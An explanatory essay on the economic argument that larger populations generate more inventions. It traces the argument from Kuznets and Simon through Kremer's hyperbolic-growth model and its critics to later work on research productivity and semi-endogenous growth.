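# Population, ideas and explosive growth: the argument of Kuznets and Simon, from Kremer's model to AI researchers

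## Why more people might mean more inventions

A larger population contains more inventors, and so its technology advances faster. Economists associate this claim mainly with Simon Kuznets, who built the first official estimates of US national income, and Julian Simon, who became famous for arguing that population growth does more good than harm. Their claim is in tension with Thomas Malthus's warning in 1798 that more people on the same land would mean less for each.

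Since the 1990s, the claim has also been half of an explanation for why growth sped up over human history. The other half is that better technology supports more people. If both are true, growth in either population or technology increases the other, and much depends on θ, the percentage by which the number of researchers rises when technology improves by one percent.

### Growth rates and ideas

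A quantity grows exponentially when its growth rate stays the same. At 1 percent a year, a population doubles about every 70 years. Growth is hyperbolic when the rate itself rises as the quantity gets bigger. Suppose a population starts out growing by 1 percent a year, but its growth rate is proportional to its size. The first doubling takes 50 years, the next 25, the one after that twelve and a half, and all the doublings together fit within a century. The equation is dP/dt = kP², and its solution, P(t) = P₀/(1 − kP₀t), reaches infinity at t = 1/(kP₀). No real population can become infinite, so the pattern must end before then. Still, the historical estimates that Michael Kremer assembled in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) look more hyperbolic than exponential. About 4 million people were alive in 10,000 BC, and the population was growing by 0.0045 percent a year. In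 1750 there were 720 million, growing by 0.45 percent, and in 1960 there were 3 billion, growing by 2 percent.

In this literature, technology means the stock of productive ideas, measured by how much output a given set of inputs yields. Economists write it as A. Unlike land and tools, ideas are nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves no less of it for anyone else. Two farmers cannot plough with the same ox at the same time, but both can follow the same crop rotation, and working out the rotation takes the same effort however many farmers adopt it. The argument for larger populations depends on this property. Twice as many people would produce twice as many ideas, and everyone could use all of them. If ideas were rival, they would have to be split among twice as many users, leaving each person with no more than before.

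The simplest equation for how fast technology grows, the idea production function, is

growth rate of A = δL

where L is the number of researchers and δ is research productivity, the amount that each researcher adds to the growth rate. Jones (2022), in *Human Capital and Innovation*, traces this form to Paul Romer's growth model of 1990. Romer assumed that the yearly addition to A equals δ × A × L, so that existing ideas help people find new ones; dividing by A gives the growth rate. If a million researchers produce growth of 2 percent a year, two million produce 4 percent, and go on doing so. Economists call any influence of population size on technology a scale effect, and a lasting rise in the growth rate is the strong kind.

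With L constant, the equation makes technology grow only exponentially, not explosively. For growth to accelerate, L must rise as A rises, and that relationship depends on θ. The equation also assumes that each proportional advance is as easy as the one before, an assumption many economists later gave up.

### Kuznets's argument

Kuznets made his case at a conference on population in industrial countries, in the chapter *Population Change and Aggregate Output* (1960). The demographer Ansley Coale summarizes it in his *Introduction to "Demographic and Economic Change in Developed Countries"* (1960). Technical knowledge is crucial to raising productivity. If geniuses make up a fixed proportion of any population, a larger population has more of them, and its science and technology progress faster. The last step, that their discoveries reach everybody, follows from nonrivalry, provided that nothing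 stops the ideas from spreading. Coale words the argument cautiously, writing that Kuznets "speculates" and that a larger population "might" contain more geniuses.

The premise that a fixed share of people are born with exceptional talent is hard to check. Pooley (2025), in *More People Mean More Genius Innovators*, applies it literally. The world held about 450 million people in Leonardo da Vinci's day. If Leonardo was the cleverest of them, a bell curve puts his IQ at about 188, and today's eight billion should include some 18 people like him. Pooley names Elon Musk as one and asks where the other 17 are. The figure of 18 rests on the guess that Leonardo really was one in 450 million. Even if the premise is right, the share of people who get to use their talent varies. Kenny (2023), in *The Ultimate Resource is Peaking*, puts most weight on this gap between talent and opportunity. With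 fewer potential innovators ahead, Kenny argues, continued rapid progress will require much less discrimination over who gets the chance to innovate. The L in the equation has to count people in a position to invent, who in most places and periods have been a small part of the population.

Kuznets also made a stronger claim. As Kremer reports it, Kuznets pointed to the concentration of innovation in cities and argued that each inventor becomes more productive in a larger population, because contact between minds is more intense and people can specialise more narrowly. The argument from a fixed share of talent needs only that a second thousand inventors produce as much as the first thousand. The two claims imply different values of λ, the percentage rise in research output when the number of researchers rises by one percent. If output is proportional to the number of researchers, λ is 1. Under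 Kuznets's stronger claim it is above 1, and at 1.2, for example, doubling the researchers multiplies their output by 2.3.

Cities are weak evidence for the stronger claim, because inventive people move to them. The economist Ricardo Hausmann, in PBS's *Hotbeds of genius and innovation depend on these key ingredients*, observes that places moving into more advanced work rely heavily on talent from outside. Mikko Packalen and Jay Bhattacharya tested whether density helps inventors, using US patents granted between 1836 and 2010 and the population density where each inventor lived. Maas (2015) reported on their work in *Why today's inventors can live anywhere*, a title which implies that inventors no longer need to live in dense places.

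### Objections, and Kuznets's own caution

Coale recorded two objections from the conference discussion. The first was that information crosses borders, so the argument applies to the population of the world and not to that of any one nation. Kuznets's own reasoning almost requires this correction. But if ideas travel at all, even slowly, the most convenient test, comparing countries by size, reveals little about whether more people produce more inventions. Belgium has fewer people than Zaire, as Kremer points out, and is rich because its skills and institutions allow it to use technology that other countries invented. The argument can still be tested on the world as a whole over very long periods, or on societies with no contact between them, and Kremer later studied both.

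The second objection was that classical Greece, Renaissance Italy, the England of Bacon and Newton, and Budapest in the 1920s and 1930s all had extraordinary bursts of intellectual work without having a large share of the world's people. In terms of the equation, δ must vary enormously from place to place. A society with a hundredth of another's population can produce as many ideas if each person is a hundred times as productive. Kremer accepts that institutions may explain most of the differences in research output between countries, or over short periods. He argues that the effect of population will still be visible in the long run, as long as those differences are unrelated to population. This argument works over millennia but is not much use for a single decade. The writer Eric Weiner says in the PBS report that Athens was not a huge city but was very dense, with a great deal of interaction.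 If so, Athens supports Kuznets's claim about contact but weakens his claim about numbers.

Kuznets did not think that fast population growth was good for every country either. In *Population and Economic Growth* (1967), he restated the basic idea, "More population means more creators and producers", and asked why larger numbers should not achieve what smaller numbers had. He spent most of the paper on reasons they might not, such as the equipment that additional workers need and the support that additional children need. In his first calculation, raising population growth from 1 to 3 percent a year, while output per head kept growing at 2 percent, cut consumption per person (adjusted for age) by about 16 percent. Kuznets doubted that the loss would be so small, because the calculation treated physical capital as the only source of rising output per head. Counting schooling and health as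 investment too could more than double the loss, though he had no good estimate of how much to count.

He concluded that poor countries suffered more from weak political and social institutions than from high birth rates, but that efforts to lower birth rates were still "fully warranted". Across forty poor countries, with data mostly from the early 1950s to 1964, he found a rank correlation of 0.11 between population growth and growth in output per head, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The result is evidence against blaming poverty mainly on population growth. It has little bearing on his argument of 1960, because these countries could draw on a large stock of technology that others had already tested but lacked the means to apply it. An extra child in such a country uses resources at home within a year, while any invention the child makes comes decades later and mostly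 benefits people elsewhere.

Kuznets regarded the population boom of the nineteenth century as both a consequence and a cause of economic growth, according to his former student Robert Fogel in *Some Notes on the Scientific Methods of Simon Kuznets* (1987). But by 1967 he expected successful development to lead parents to have fewer children and educate them better. In that case, more technology would eventually slow population growth.

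### Simon's version

Julian Simon made the argument most confidently, first in *The Economics of Population Growth* (1977) and then for general readers in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981, second edition 1996), whose title refers to human imagination. In the second edition's chapter *Population's Effects on Technology and Productivity*, Simon credits Kuznets with recently reviving the idea and traces it back to the English economist William Petty. Petty wrote in 1682 that "one ingenious curious man" was more likely to be found among 4 million people than among 400.

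Simon based the argument on ordinary workers rather than geniuses. He wrote that much technical progress comes from people with little education and low pay, such as the taxi dispatcher who finds a better way to deploy ten cabs. His favourite case came from a local newspaper in Illinois. William Vircks's father had built a hand-cranked machine for lifting drywall to the ceiling. It stood in a corner for years until Vircks tinkered with it, patented it in 1969 and sold about a hundred. One buyer, a professional drywaller named Harold Propst, added an electric motor, and the two men went into business together. Simon's version gives the claim a stronger basis than Kuznets's because it needs no assumption about the far end of the IQ curve. It also counts nearly every worker as a potential inventor, so L comes much closer to the whole population.

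Simon's evidence is weaker than the argument itself. He notes that productivity has grown faster in the past century than when fewer people were alive, even though early humans had all the easy discoveries still to make. That fits his view, but it would also fit if technology drove population instead. In Britain between the 1500s and the 1800s, people filed more agricultural patents and published more books on farming when the population was larger. They also did so when food was more expensive, which suggests that need mattered as well as the number of people.

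Simon's boldest claim is that, in the long run, the knowledge additional people contribute outweighs all the costs of population growth. He conceded in the conclusion to *The Ultimate Resource* that added people are at first a burden. Eden and Kuruc give a reason to expect the benefits to overtake the costs in *The long run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*. Spreading fixed natural resources over more people causes a lasting loss of income that does not compound, while additional innovation raises the growth rate. Suppose a population 10 percent larger has 3 percent less income per head because land is scarcer, but its technology grows at 1.1 percent a year instead of 1.0. Its income per head catches up after about thirty years and stays ahead from then on. If growth equals δL, the permanent gain in growth eventually outweighs the fixed loss, however large the loss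 and however small the gain. Simon's long-run claim therefore depends on that equation, and it becomes much less certain if each advance makes the next one harder.

### The case of China and India

Simon himself asked why, if more people make more discoveries, China and India were not the most advanced countries. His first answer was that both were poor and so could educate relatively few of their people. Even so, he noted, India had one of the world's largest scientific communities, and he asked whether anyone would bet on Sweden or Holland over Britain, Russia or even India to make nuclear fusion practical.

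He saw that this only moves the question back, since today's rich countries were once poor too. For the earlier period he turned to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that learning needs free government and thrives among neighbouring independent states, where no single authority can stop it. Europe was divided in this way, while China was one vast empire. In *Mobility, Creativity, and Technological Development*, the economic historian Joel Mokyr (2005) similarly argues that creativity can affect the economy only in the right environment, and he credits the European Enlightenment with helping to create that environment.

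These answers are plausible, but they make it impossible to test the claim by comparing countries. A populous country that leads counts as support, and one that lags is said to have had bad institutions. Simon came close to including this exception in the thesis itself. The summary of another chapter, *Population Growth, Natural Resources, and Future Generations*, is headed with the statement that the ultimate resource is the human imagination "in a free society". Hume's explanation raises a further problem, because it makes the size of the Chinese state one of the causes of China's slow progress. Kremer's defence requires δ to be unrelated to population, but the two may be related if large populations tend to live under large empires.

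The part about poverty can at least be stated precisely. If crowding makes people poorer and poorer people invent less, then on Kremer's figures, with land earning a third of output, adding people would reduce total invention only if each person's chance of inventing rose faster than the cube of income. Researchers could in principle measure whether it does. Simon's answer also implies that China and India should produce far more new knowledge once they can afford to educate their people. China has since done so on an enormous scale under a one-party state, which fits what Simon said about schooling but fits poorly with what he took from Hume. The claim is therefore testable as a statement about what happens when population changes and institutions do not, but as an account of which country leads at a given moment, it fits too many outcomes to be tested.

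### How the claim reached growth theory

Around 1990, growth models by Romer and, soon afterwards, by Philippe Aghion, Peter Howitt, Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman derived a scale effect in a different way, from nonrivalry. The cost of inventing something does not depend on how many people will use it, so if a fixed share of resources goes to research, a larger population does more research and technology advances faster. Kremer writes that economists mostly dismissed this implication because it seemed to fit the facts badly.

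Kremer took the argument seriously and cited different sources for its two parts. He cited Kenneth Arrow (1962) and Romer (1990) for the point about the cost of invention, and Kuznets (1960) and Simon (1977, 1981) for the view that a larger population means more potential inventors. A footnote also mentions Ted Baxter, the newsreader character on *The Mary Tyler Moore Show*, who planned to have six children in the hope that one of them would solve the population problem.

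## Kremer's model of population and technology

Kremer combined the claim that more people produce more ideas with Malthus's assumption that technology limits the size of the population. Together, these two premises imply that population growth speeds up as population rises. Kremer tested this prediction on a million years of population estimates.

### The two halves of the loop

Suppose that everyone lives off a fixed amount of land. Total output Y depends on technology A and population p:

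Y = A × p^α

The exponent α is below 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less output than the one before. If α is two-thirds, doubling the population raises output by only 59 percent, and income per head falls by about a fifth.

Malthus assumed that population grows when income per head is above a certain level and shrinks when it is below. That level can be higher than bare survival requires, and it can differ between societies. In the simplest version of Kremer's model, population adjusts at once. If an invention raises output by 1 percent, the population immediately grows until income per head returns to that level.

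Income per head is A × p^(α−1). For it to stay constant, population must rise by 1/(1−α) percent whenever technology improves by 1 percent. With α at two-thirds, that is 3 percent. Everyone in this model is a potential inventor, so 1/(1−α) is also θ, the response of researchers to technology. Since 1−α is land's share of output, θ is one divided by that share. Fixed land is the only thing that limits population, so each improvement supports more people when land's share is smaller. If land earned a tenth of output instead of a third, θ would be 10.

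In this version, better technology increases population but never average income. Available estimates show roughly this pattern for most of history. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, cites the economic historian Angus Maddison's figures for average world income, which rose only from $467 a year in AD 1 to $566 in 1500. Over the same period, population grew two and a half times. The early income figures are very uncertain, but a large rise in living standards before 1500 would be hard to reconcile with them.

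The other half of the loop is the simplest idea production function, with the whole population counted as researchers. Technology then grows at the rate δp. Since population grows θ times as fast as technology,

growth rate of p = θδp = kp

where k stands for θδ. This is the equation for hyperbolic growth, with the solution p(t) = 1/(1/p₀ − kt), where p₀ is the starting population. It is an unusual prediction. If technology improved at a constant rate regardless of population, population would grow exponentially, and its size would have no connection with its growth rate. Animal populations with a limited food supply grow more slowly as their numbers rise.

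### Running the equation forward

In Kremer's main regression, each additional billion people adds 0.524 percentage points to yearly population growth, so k is 0.00524 per billion people. If the equation starts in 1960, with 3.02 billion people, the population doubles in about 32 years, doubles again in about 16, and becomes infinite around 2023.

The real population stayed close to this path until about 1990, when the equation gives 5.7 billion and the actual figure was 5.3 billion. But the equation reaches 8 billion in 1999, more than twenty years before the world did. At today's population, it implies growth of over 4 percent a year. Actual growth peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968 and has since fallen by half, according to the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy.

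Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, had published a similar extrapolation in the journal *Science* in 1960. They reasoned, without an economic model, that creatures able to communicate can join forces against nature, so a larger population may grow faster instead of running short of food. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years. *Time* reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not really believe this would happen.

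Despite its absurd ending, the forecast did well until around 2000, when the population fell behind it. In 1994, about halfway to the forecast date, the population was still slightly ahead, as Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* That date has now passed, with a little over 8 billion people alive.

### A million years of population figures

Kremer's population series runs from one million BC to 1990 and contains 37 periods, each with a starting population and an average growth rate. It begins with about 125,000 members of *Homo erectus*, whom he included because they made tools. If the model is right, regressing growth on population should give a positive slope and an intercept of zero. If technology advances independently of population, the slope should be zero and the intercept positive.

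The results fit the model. The slope is 0.524, with a standard error of 0.026, and the intercept is almost zero. Population accounts for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates (R² = 0.92). But this regression gives a decade in the twentieth century the same weight as a period of hundreds of thousands of years. When Kremer gave longer periods more weight, the slope barely changed, at 0.504, but R² fell to 0.62. Much of the close fit therefore comes from recent decades, when both population and growth were far higher than ever before.

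Kremer also left out the data from before 200 BC, which gave slopes of 0.54 and 0.55. Using only periods of about 200 years doubled the slope to 1.11. The model implies a higher slope for longer periods, because growth has more time to speed up within them. Three other sets of population estimates gave slopes between 0.50 and 0.82, though one of them contained only five periods.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the estimates are not independent. Roodman describes how authors copied, adjusted and extended one another's numbers until a consensus formed. Kremer took his figures for 10,000 BC to 1900 from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Maddison's alternative series also relies heavily on that atlas for all dates before 1500, as What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) explains.

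### How much the ancient figures can show

Ben Garfinkel made the most detailed case against this evidence in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in a much older book. He concluded that growth clearly sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but that there is almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. A single jump from slow to fast growth fits the data at least as well.

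Kremer had anticipated part of this. He argued that random errors in the population estimates count against his model, because an estimate that is too low makes growth in the following period look too high, so small populations seem to grow quickly. Errors shaped by the estimator's own theory would be more serious, but McEvedy and Jones seem to have imagined population jumping after great inventions and then levelling off, which is not the pattern his model predicts. He also denied that the trend appears only in modern times. In his figures, growth averaged less than 0.001 percent a year before 10,000 BC, 0.037 percent from then until AD 1, and 0.073 percent from AD 1 to 1600.

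The last of those steps depends on an uncertain estimate of the population in AD 1. Kremer's main series gives 170 million, but the demographer John Durand, one of his alternative sources, gives about 300 million. With Durand's figures for AD 1 and 1500, growth slowed slightly, from about 0.043 percent a year before AD 1 to 0.035 percent from then until 1500. Errors of that size are quite possible for a date with no world census. If Durand's figures are right, the evidence that growth accelerated after farming began depends on the change around the Industrial Revolution, which is the event in dispute.

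Garfinkel also repeated the regression while adding the periods one at a time, starting in 10,000 BC. He let the growth rate depend on population raised to some power. A power of zero means exponential growth, and any power above zero means acceleration. The estimate was not reliably above zero until the data reached about 1750. Giving more weight to longer periods changed that result, but mainly because of a single period, from 10,000 to 5,000 BC, when farming began. He also argued that a sudden, permanent rise in the growth rate would produce a positive power in the full data even if the rate had been constant before and after it. The regression therefore cannot distinguish gradual acceleration from one large jump.

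In a reply to Garfinkel, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the figures between AD 1 and 1500 are too noisy to use, but argued that discarding them removes evidence both for and against smooth acceleration. He added that growth kept rising after 1500, where the data are better, and that a theory of a few separate bursts of exponential growth fits that period badly, even though it has more adjustable numbers than a single equation and so should fit better.

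Roodman objected that Kremer's regression adds an independent error to each period's growth, however long the period is. But a plague early in a thousand-year period reduces the population, and under Kremer's model this slows growth for the rest of the period. Roodman therefore built a model in which random shocks occur continuously and affect later growth. When he fitted it to population data since 10,000 BC, he found that the growth rate rises roughly with the square root of population, whereas Kremer had found that it rises in direct proportion.

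That is still hyperbolic growth, but it takes longer to reach infinity. The time remaining is one divided by the product of the power and the current growth rate. At 2 percent growth, a power of 1 leaves 50 years and a power of one-half leaves 100. Roodman's median date for reaching infinity is 2175 for population, with a standard error of 48 years, and 2047 for total world output. He does not expect output to become infinite, but takes the result as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than the past two centuries suggest.

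His checks also give some support to the idea of a jump. Output was increasingly above the model's predictions in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and has been increasingly below them since 1960. Independent random shocks should not produce such long runs in one direction. Kremer also found signs of a break in 1800 when he ended his data in 1960, and thought it plausible that something had made each person more inventive.

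Kremer had a good answer to another rival explanation, that technological growth speeds up by itself regardless of population. For this explanation to match the historical record, each doubling of technology would have to multiply its growth rate by eight. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not rise eightfold. The argument does not rule out a jump caused by new institutions or a new scientific culture, because neither requires a fixed relationship between the level of technology and its growth rate.

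### Societies that lost contact

A better test would use evidence from before the Industrial Revolution. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between several inhabited regions. Kremer treated this separation as a natural experiment. If the regions began with similar technology and population densities, the larger ones had more people and should have invented more. By 1500 they should also have had more people per square kilometre.

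| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 (millions) | People per km² | Density implied by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85 (used to set k) |
| Americas | 38.4 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | 0 | 0 | not calculated |

The technological ranking in 1500 matches the ranking by land area. The Old World led, followed by the Americas, which had cities, farms and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians did the same without boomerangs, spear-throwers or stone tools with handles. On tiny Flinders Island, the population died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut the island off. Kremer calculated that if technology had nothing to do with population, the four regions with survivors would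 fall into this order by chance one time in 24, or one time in 120 with Flinders Island included.

Those odds hold only if nothing else about a large landmass helps its inhabitants. But a large landmass is likely to have more plants and animals worth domesticating, an advantage the geographer Jared Diamond later made famous. That could produce the same order even if the number of inventors made no difference. Five regions are too few to separate the two explanations.

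The model does worse on the densities, which are a more demanding test. Kremer assumed that every region started with 0.031 people per square kilometre, and chose k so that the Old World would reach its actual density. This k is more than six times the one from his regression, and with it the model predicts less than a sixth of the actual density of the Americas. Starting with more people and treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region raises the American figure to about 0.2, which is still too low. His population estimate for the Americas is at the low end of the published range, and a higher estimate would widen the gap.

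The model does better on Australia and Tasmania, but only because it predicts that their densities would hardly change, so those two results depend on the assumed starting density. *Stochastic models support rapid peopling of Late Pleistocene Sahul* uses how much plant growth the land could support to estimate the maximum population density of Ice Age Australia and New Guinea, which then formed one landmass. Its estimate is about 0.55 people per square kilometre, some 18 times Kremer's figure.

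In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), the anthropologists Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing equipment of ten Pacific island groups around the time of first contact with Europeans. They counted the tools and their working parts. The science writer Matt Ridley gives the example of a stick for prying clams off a reef, which scored 1, and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever, which scored 16. Islands with more people had more kinds of tools, and more complicated ones. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013), Mark Collard and colleagues found the same in 40 farming and herding societies, even after allowing for the risk of food shortages.

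Among hunter-gatherers, the link between population size and tool complexity mostly disappears. Several surveys found that the risk of running out of food predicts tool complexity better than population density does. Collard and colleagues, in a review quoted in *Expanding the causal menu*, conclude that more than two-thirds of all tests fail to support an effect of population size. Read (2012), in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity*, disputes the effect for Tasmania, the Arctic and Oceania.

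Even the story of Tasmania is contested. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* cites a review of the archaeological record that found that Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but made more complex things, including clothes and canoes. The same paper describes an experiment in which people built paper planes after seeing one, two or four earlier designs. Over successive rounds, the planes flew further only when each person saw a single design, perhaps because people struggled to remember several.

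These studies measure something slightly different from what Kremer's model describes. A tool kit reflects how much a society has kept as well as how much it has invented, and small groups may forget more. A paper-plane experiment lasts a few rounds, so it provides little evidence about invention over thousands of years. Still, the link between population and technology has the least support among hunter-gatherers, who were most of the world's people for most of the million years in Kremer's data. The case for the loop is stronger for the period after farming began.

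### Why the loop ended

The simple model cannot explain why population growth has slowed since the 1960s. In Kremer's fuller version, population takes time to respond to income. To keep up with technology that improves by 0.1 percent a year, population has to grow by 0.3 percent a year, which requires an income slightly above the level at which population stays constant. As technology improves faster, population must also grow faster, which requires a higher income. Average income therefore rises slowly even while population growth and technological progress are speeding each other up.

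The number of children people can have limits how fast population can grow. The world's population has never grown faster than the 2.1 percent a year it reached in 1968. If θ is 3, even that rate is too slow to keep up with technology that improves by more than 0.7 percent a year. Beyond this point, the slow rise in incomes becomes a fast one.

Richer families then began to have fewer children, a change called the demographic transition. Kremer lists several explanations that economists had proposed. When wages rise, parents give up more income to spend time on children, especially if women's wages rise relative to men's. Parents may also choose to educate a few children well, and support between the generations changes as societies grow richer. Worldwide, the average number of births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to United Nations figures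 that Roodman cites.

On this account, better technology ended the loop by raising incomes, which led to smaller families. Neither famine nor a shortage of land was needed. θ was about 3 while better technology led to more people, but it fell towards zero once higher incomes began to reduce family size, and it may now be negative.

A lower θ stops population growth from accelerating, but in the simple model technological growth still accelerates. If technology grows at the rate δp, its growth rate should rise for as long as population does. The world has more than twice as many people as in 1960, so technology should be improving more than twice as fast. Yet by Roodman's figures, income per head in the United States, long one of the most technologically advanced countries, has grown at a steady average of 1.7 percent a year since 1820.

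## How diminishing returns change the effect of population on growth

The mismatch between steady growth and a rising population is much larger when we count only researchers. The economist Charles Jones argued in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) that models in which more researchers bring permanently faster growth do not fit the record of the industrial countries.

Jones (2004) reports in *Growth and Ideas* that the number of scientists and engineers doing research in the United States, Japan, Germany, France and Britain rose more than eightfold between 1950 and 1993. If growth were proportional to the number of researchers, American growth should have risen to about 15 percent a year. Income per head grew by 1.95 percent a year between 1950 and 1994, compared with 1.75 percent between 1870 and 1929. Kremer thought the simple equation might still hold, because temporary factors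 or faults in how economists measure technology could explain the stable growth after the war, though an eightfold discrepancy is a lot for these to explain.

### When each advance makes the next one harder

Jones's solution was to let research become harder as technology improves. The general idea production function is

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

where β measures how strongly each advance makes the next proportional advance harder. (Many papers write φ for 1 − β.) With β at 0 and λ at 1, this is the old equation. If β is between 0 and 1, past ideas still help, in that each researcher adds a larger absolute amount to A every year, but the percentage gain shrinks. Above 1, even the absolute amount shrinks. Jones compares that case to a pond stocked with only a hundred fish, where each catch makes the next one harder.

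Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) estimated β for the US economy in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. To measure research effort, they divided spending on research, software and similar products by the wages of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could hire. This number has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while growth in total factor productivity, the usual measure of A, has fallen by somewhat less than half. Each researcher's contribution to the growth rate therefore fell by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years.

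Research productivity fell by about 5 percent a year while technology improved by about 1.5 percent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a β of more than 3, and Bloom and colleagues report 3.4. At that value, each time technology doubles, a researcher contributes about a tenth as much to the growth rate as before. Bloom and colleagues also found falling research productivity in most of the narrower fields they examined, including computer chips, corn, soybeans and wheat, though it rose on one of their two measures for cotton.

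The estimate depends on what counts as research. If informal tinkering made up a larger share of research in the 1930s than it does today, total research effort has risen less than 23-fold and β is lower. Bloom and colleagues also mention that established firms may have shifted towards research that protects their market position. In that case, measured research productivity would fall even if ideas were no harder to find.

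### Growth that depends on a growing population

Suppose the number of researchers grows by n percent a year. In the fraction δL^λ/A^β, the top then grows by λn percent a year, and the bottom grows β times as fast as technology. If technology grows faster than λn/β, the bottom gains on the top and growth slows. If technology grows more slowly than that, growth picks up. It therefore settles at

long-run growth rate of A = λn/β

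Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. Research produces the growth, but the long-run growth rate depends on how fast the number of researchers increases. Growth is not guaranteed to settle at that rate in every version of the model. In *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026) show that if old knowledge goes out of date and diminishing returns are strong enough, technology can overshoot and fall back in cycles. They describe the parameter values that produce these cycles as a stress test of the theory, not an estimate.

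In the general version of his model, Kremer arrived at λ = 6/5 and β = 3/5. With these values, technology grows by 2 percent a year when the number of researchers grows by 1 percent. With λ = 1 and β = 3.4, it grows by only 0.3 percent. The results differ because Kremer treated population as the input and chose values at which population growth of 1 percent produces productivity growth of 2 percent. Bloom and colleagues instead measured research effort, which grew by 4.3 percent a year. If the input grew that much faster and productivity did not, diminishing returns must be much stronger.

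Research effort could grow faster than population because a growing share of people went into research. According to Jones (2002), that share tripled in the United States between 1950 and 1993, to just over 0.75% of workers. He attributes only about a fifth of post-war American growth to rising population in the countries that produce ideas, and the rest, in roughly equal parts, to longer schooling and more intensive research. Schooling and research intensity can't rise forever, and when they stop rising, growth should fall towards λn/β. That may be a long way off, since research still employs a small fraction of workers and China and India can supply many more researchers.

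When β is zero, doubling the population permanently raises the growth rate, which is the strong scale effect. When β is above zero, doubling the population speeds up growth only until the problems become hard enough to offset the additional researchers. Growth then returns to λn/β, but the level of technology remains 2^(λ/β) times what it would have been without the doubling. This lasting difference in level is the weak scale effect. The factor is 4 with Kremer's values and about 1.23 with β at 3.4.

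With diminishing returns, Simon's claim that new knowledge must eventually outweigh the costs of crowding no longer always holds. In the earlier example, the larger population has 10 percent more people but starts out 3 percent poorer per head. With λ at 1 and β at 3.4, its technology ends up only 2.8 percent ahead, so its income per head never quite catches up.

Jones cautions that the boundary between strong and weak effects is less sharp than it sounds. A β of 0.05 makes the effect weak, but if the number of researchers stayed constant, growth of 2 percent a year would take a thousand years to fall to 1 percent. With a β of 3.4, the same fall would take about 15 years.

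### Spreading researchers over more products

Other economists tried to explain steady growth while still assuming that ideas do not get harder to find. In models that Alwyn Young, Pietro Peretto and Peter Howitt published in 1998 and 1999, a larger population makes a wider range of products and spreads its researchers across them. If the population and the number of products both double, total research doubles too, but each product has as many researchers as before and improves at the same rate, so growth does not speed up.

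Some evidence fits this theory. Total American research spending as a share of GDP rose mostly before 1960, and since then both the share and growth have been fairly stable. The theory also implies that policy can raise growth permanently by moving a larger share of workers into research, which puts more of them on each product. In Jones's model, a research subsidy raises income but not long-run growth. However, the share has been stable largely because of defence and space programmes. Jones notes that research spending without them shows a clear upward trend, and under this theory growth should have risen too.

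Jones also objects that the theory works only if the number of products happens to rise in exact proportion to population. If it rises more slowly, each product gets ever more researchers and growth accelerates again. If it rises faster, the number of researchers per product dwindles and a subsidy no longer has a permanent effect. Even when the proportion is exact, people in a larger population are better off because they have more products to use, so the weak scale effect remains. Jones's own model requires something nearly as exact, a population that grows exponentially. He defends this assumption on the grounds that people reproduce in proportion to their numbers, which they would have to keep doing for his model to hold.

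Bloom and colleagues tested the rival theory in individual firms, where it implies that research productivity should be constant. They followed 469 listed American companies over three decades. Research effort per firm rose 3.8-fold on average, while the sales growth produced by a given amount of effort fell by a factor of nine. Fewer than one firm in twenty had roughly constant research productivity. Sales growth is a crude measure of ideas. The main sample also left out decades in which a firm's sales shrank, but relaxing that rule made little difference. The theory could still hold if research aimed at entirely new products is as productive as ever and very little of the extra effort has gone into it. Bloom and colleagues think this is unlikely but don't rule it out.

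### How strong the loop has to be

In Kremer's loop, the number of researchers does not grow at a fixed rate but responds to technology, so L is proportional to A^θ. Putting this into the idea production function gives

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λθ − β)

A 1 percent improvement in technology makes the next one β percent harder and increases the research devoted to it by λθ percent. If λθ is greater than β, growth is hyperbolic, speeding up as technology improves. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. If λθ is smaller, growth slows down.

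Under Malthus's assumption, θ is one divided by land's share of output, or about 3 when that share is a third. With Kremer's values, λθ is 3.6, well above β at 0.6, so the loop accelerates despite diminishing returns. With λ at 1 and β at 3.4, λθ is 3, slightly below β, so population growth would have slowed gently over the millennia instead of speeding up. With the same λ, it would have slowed for any β above 3.

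This rough calculation combines figures from two papers with different purposes, but the units match. Kremer uses A for total factor productivity, as do Bloom and colleagues, so in both papers a 1 percent rise in A means 1 percent more output from the same inputs.

The answer depends heavily on land's share. Kremer calls one-third a generous estimate, since landlords in sharecropping usually took less than half the crop and even in very poor economies people do work other than farming. If land earned only a tenth, λθ would be 10, far above 3.4. Population growth would then rise with population to the power of 0.66, which lies between Roodman's estimate of about one-half and Kremer's of one. Applying a β from American data since 1930 to the first farmers is also a large leap. Diminishing returns as strong as today's might have stopped the historical loop, but probably did not.

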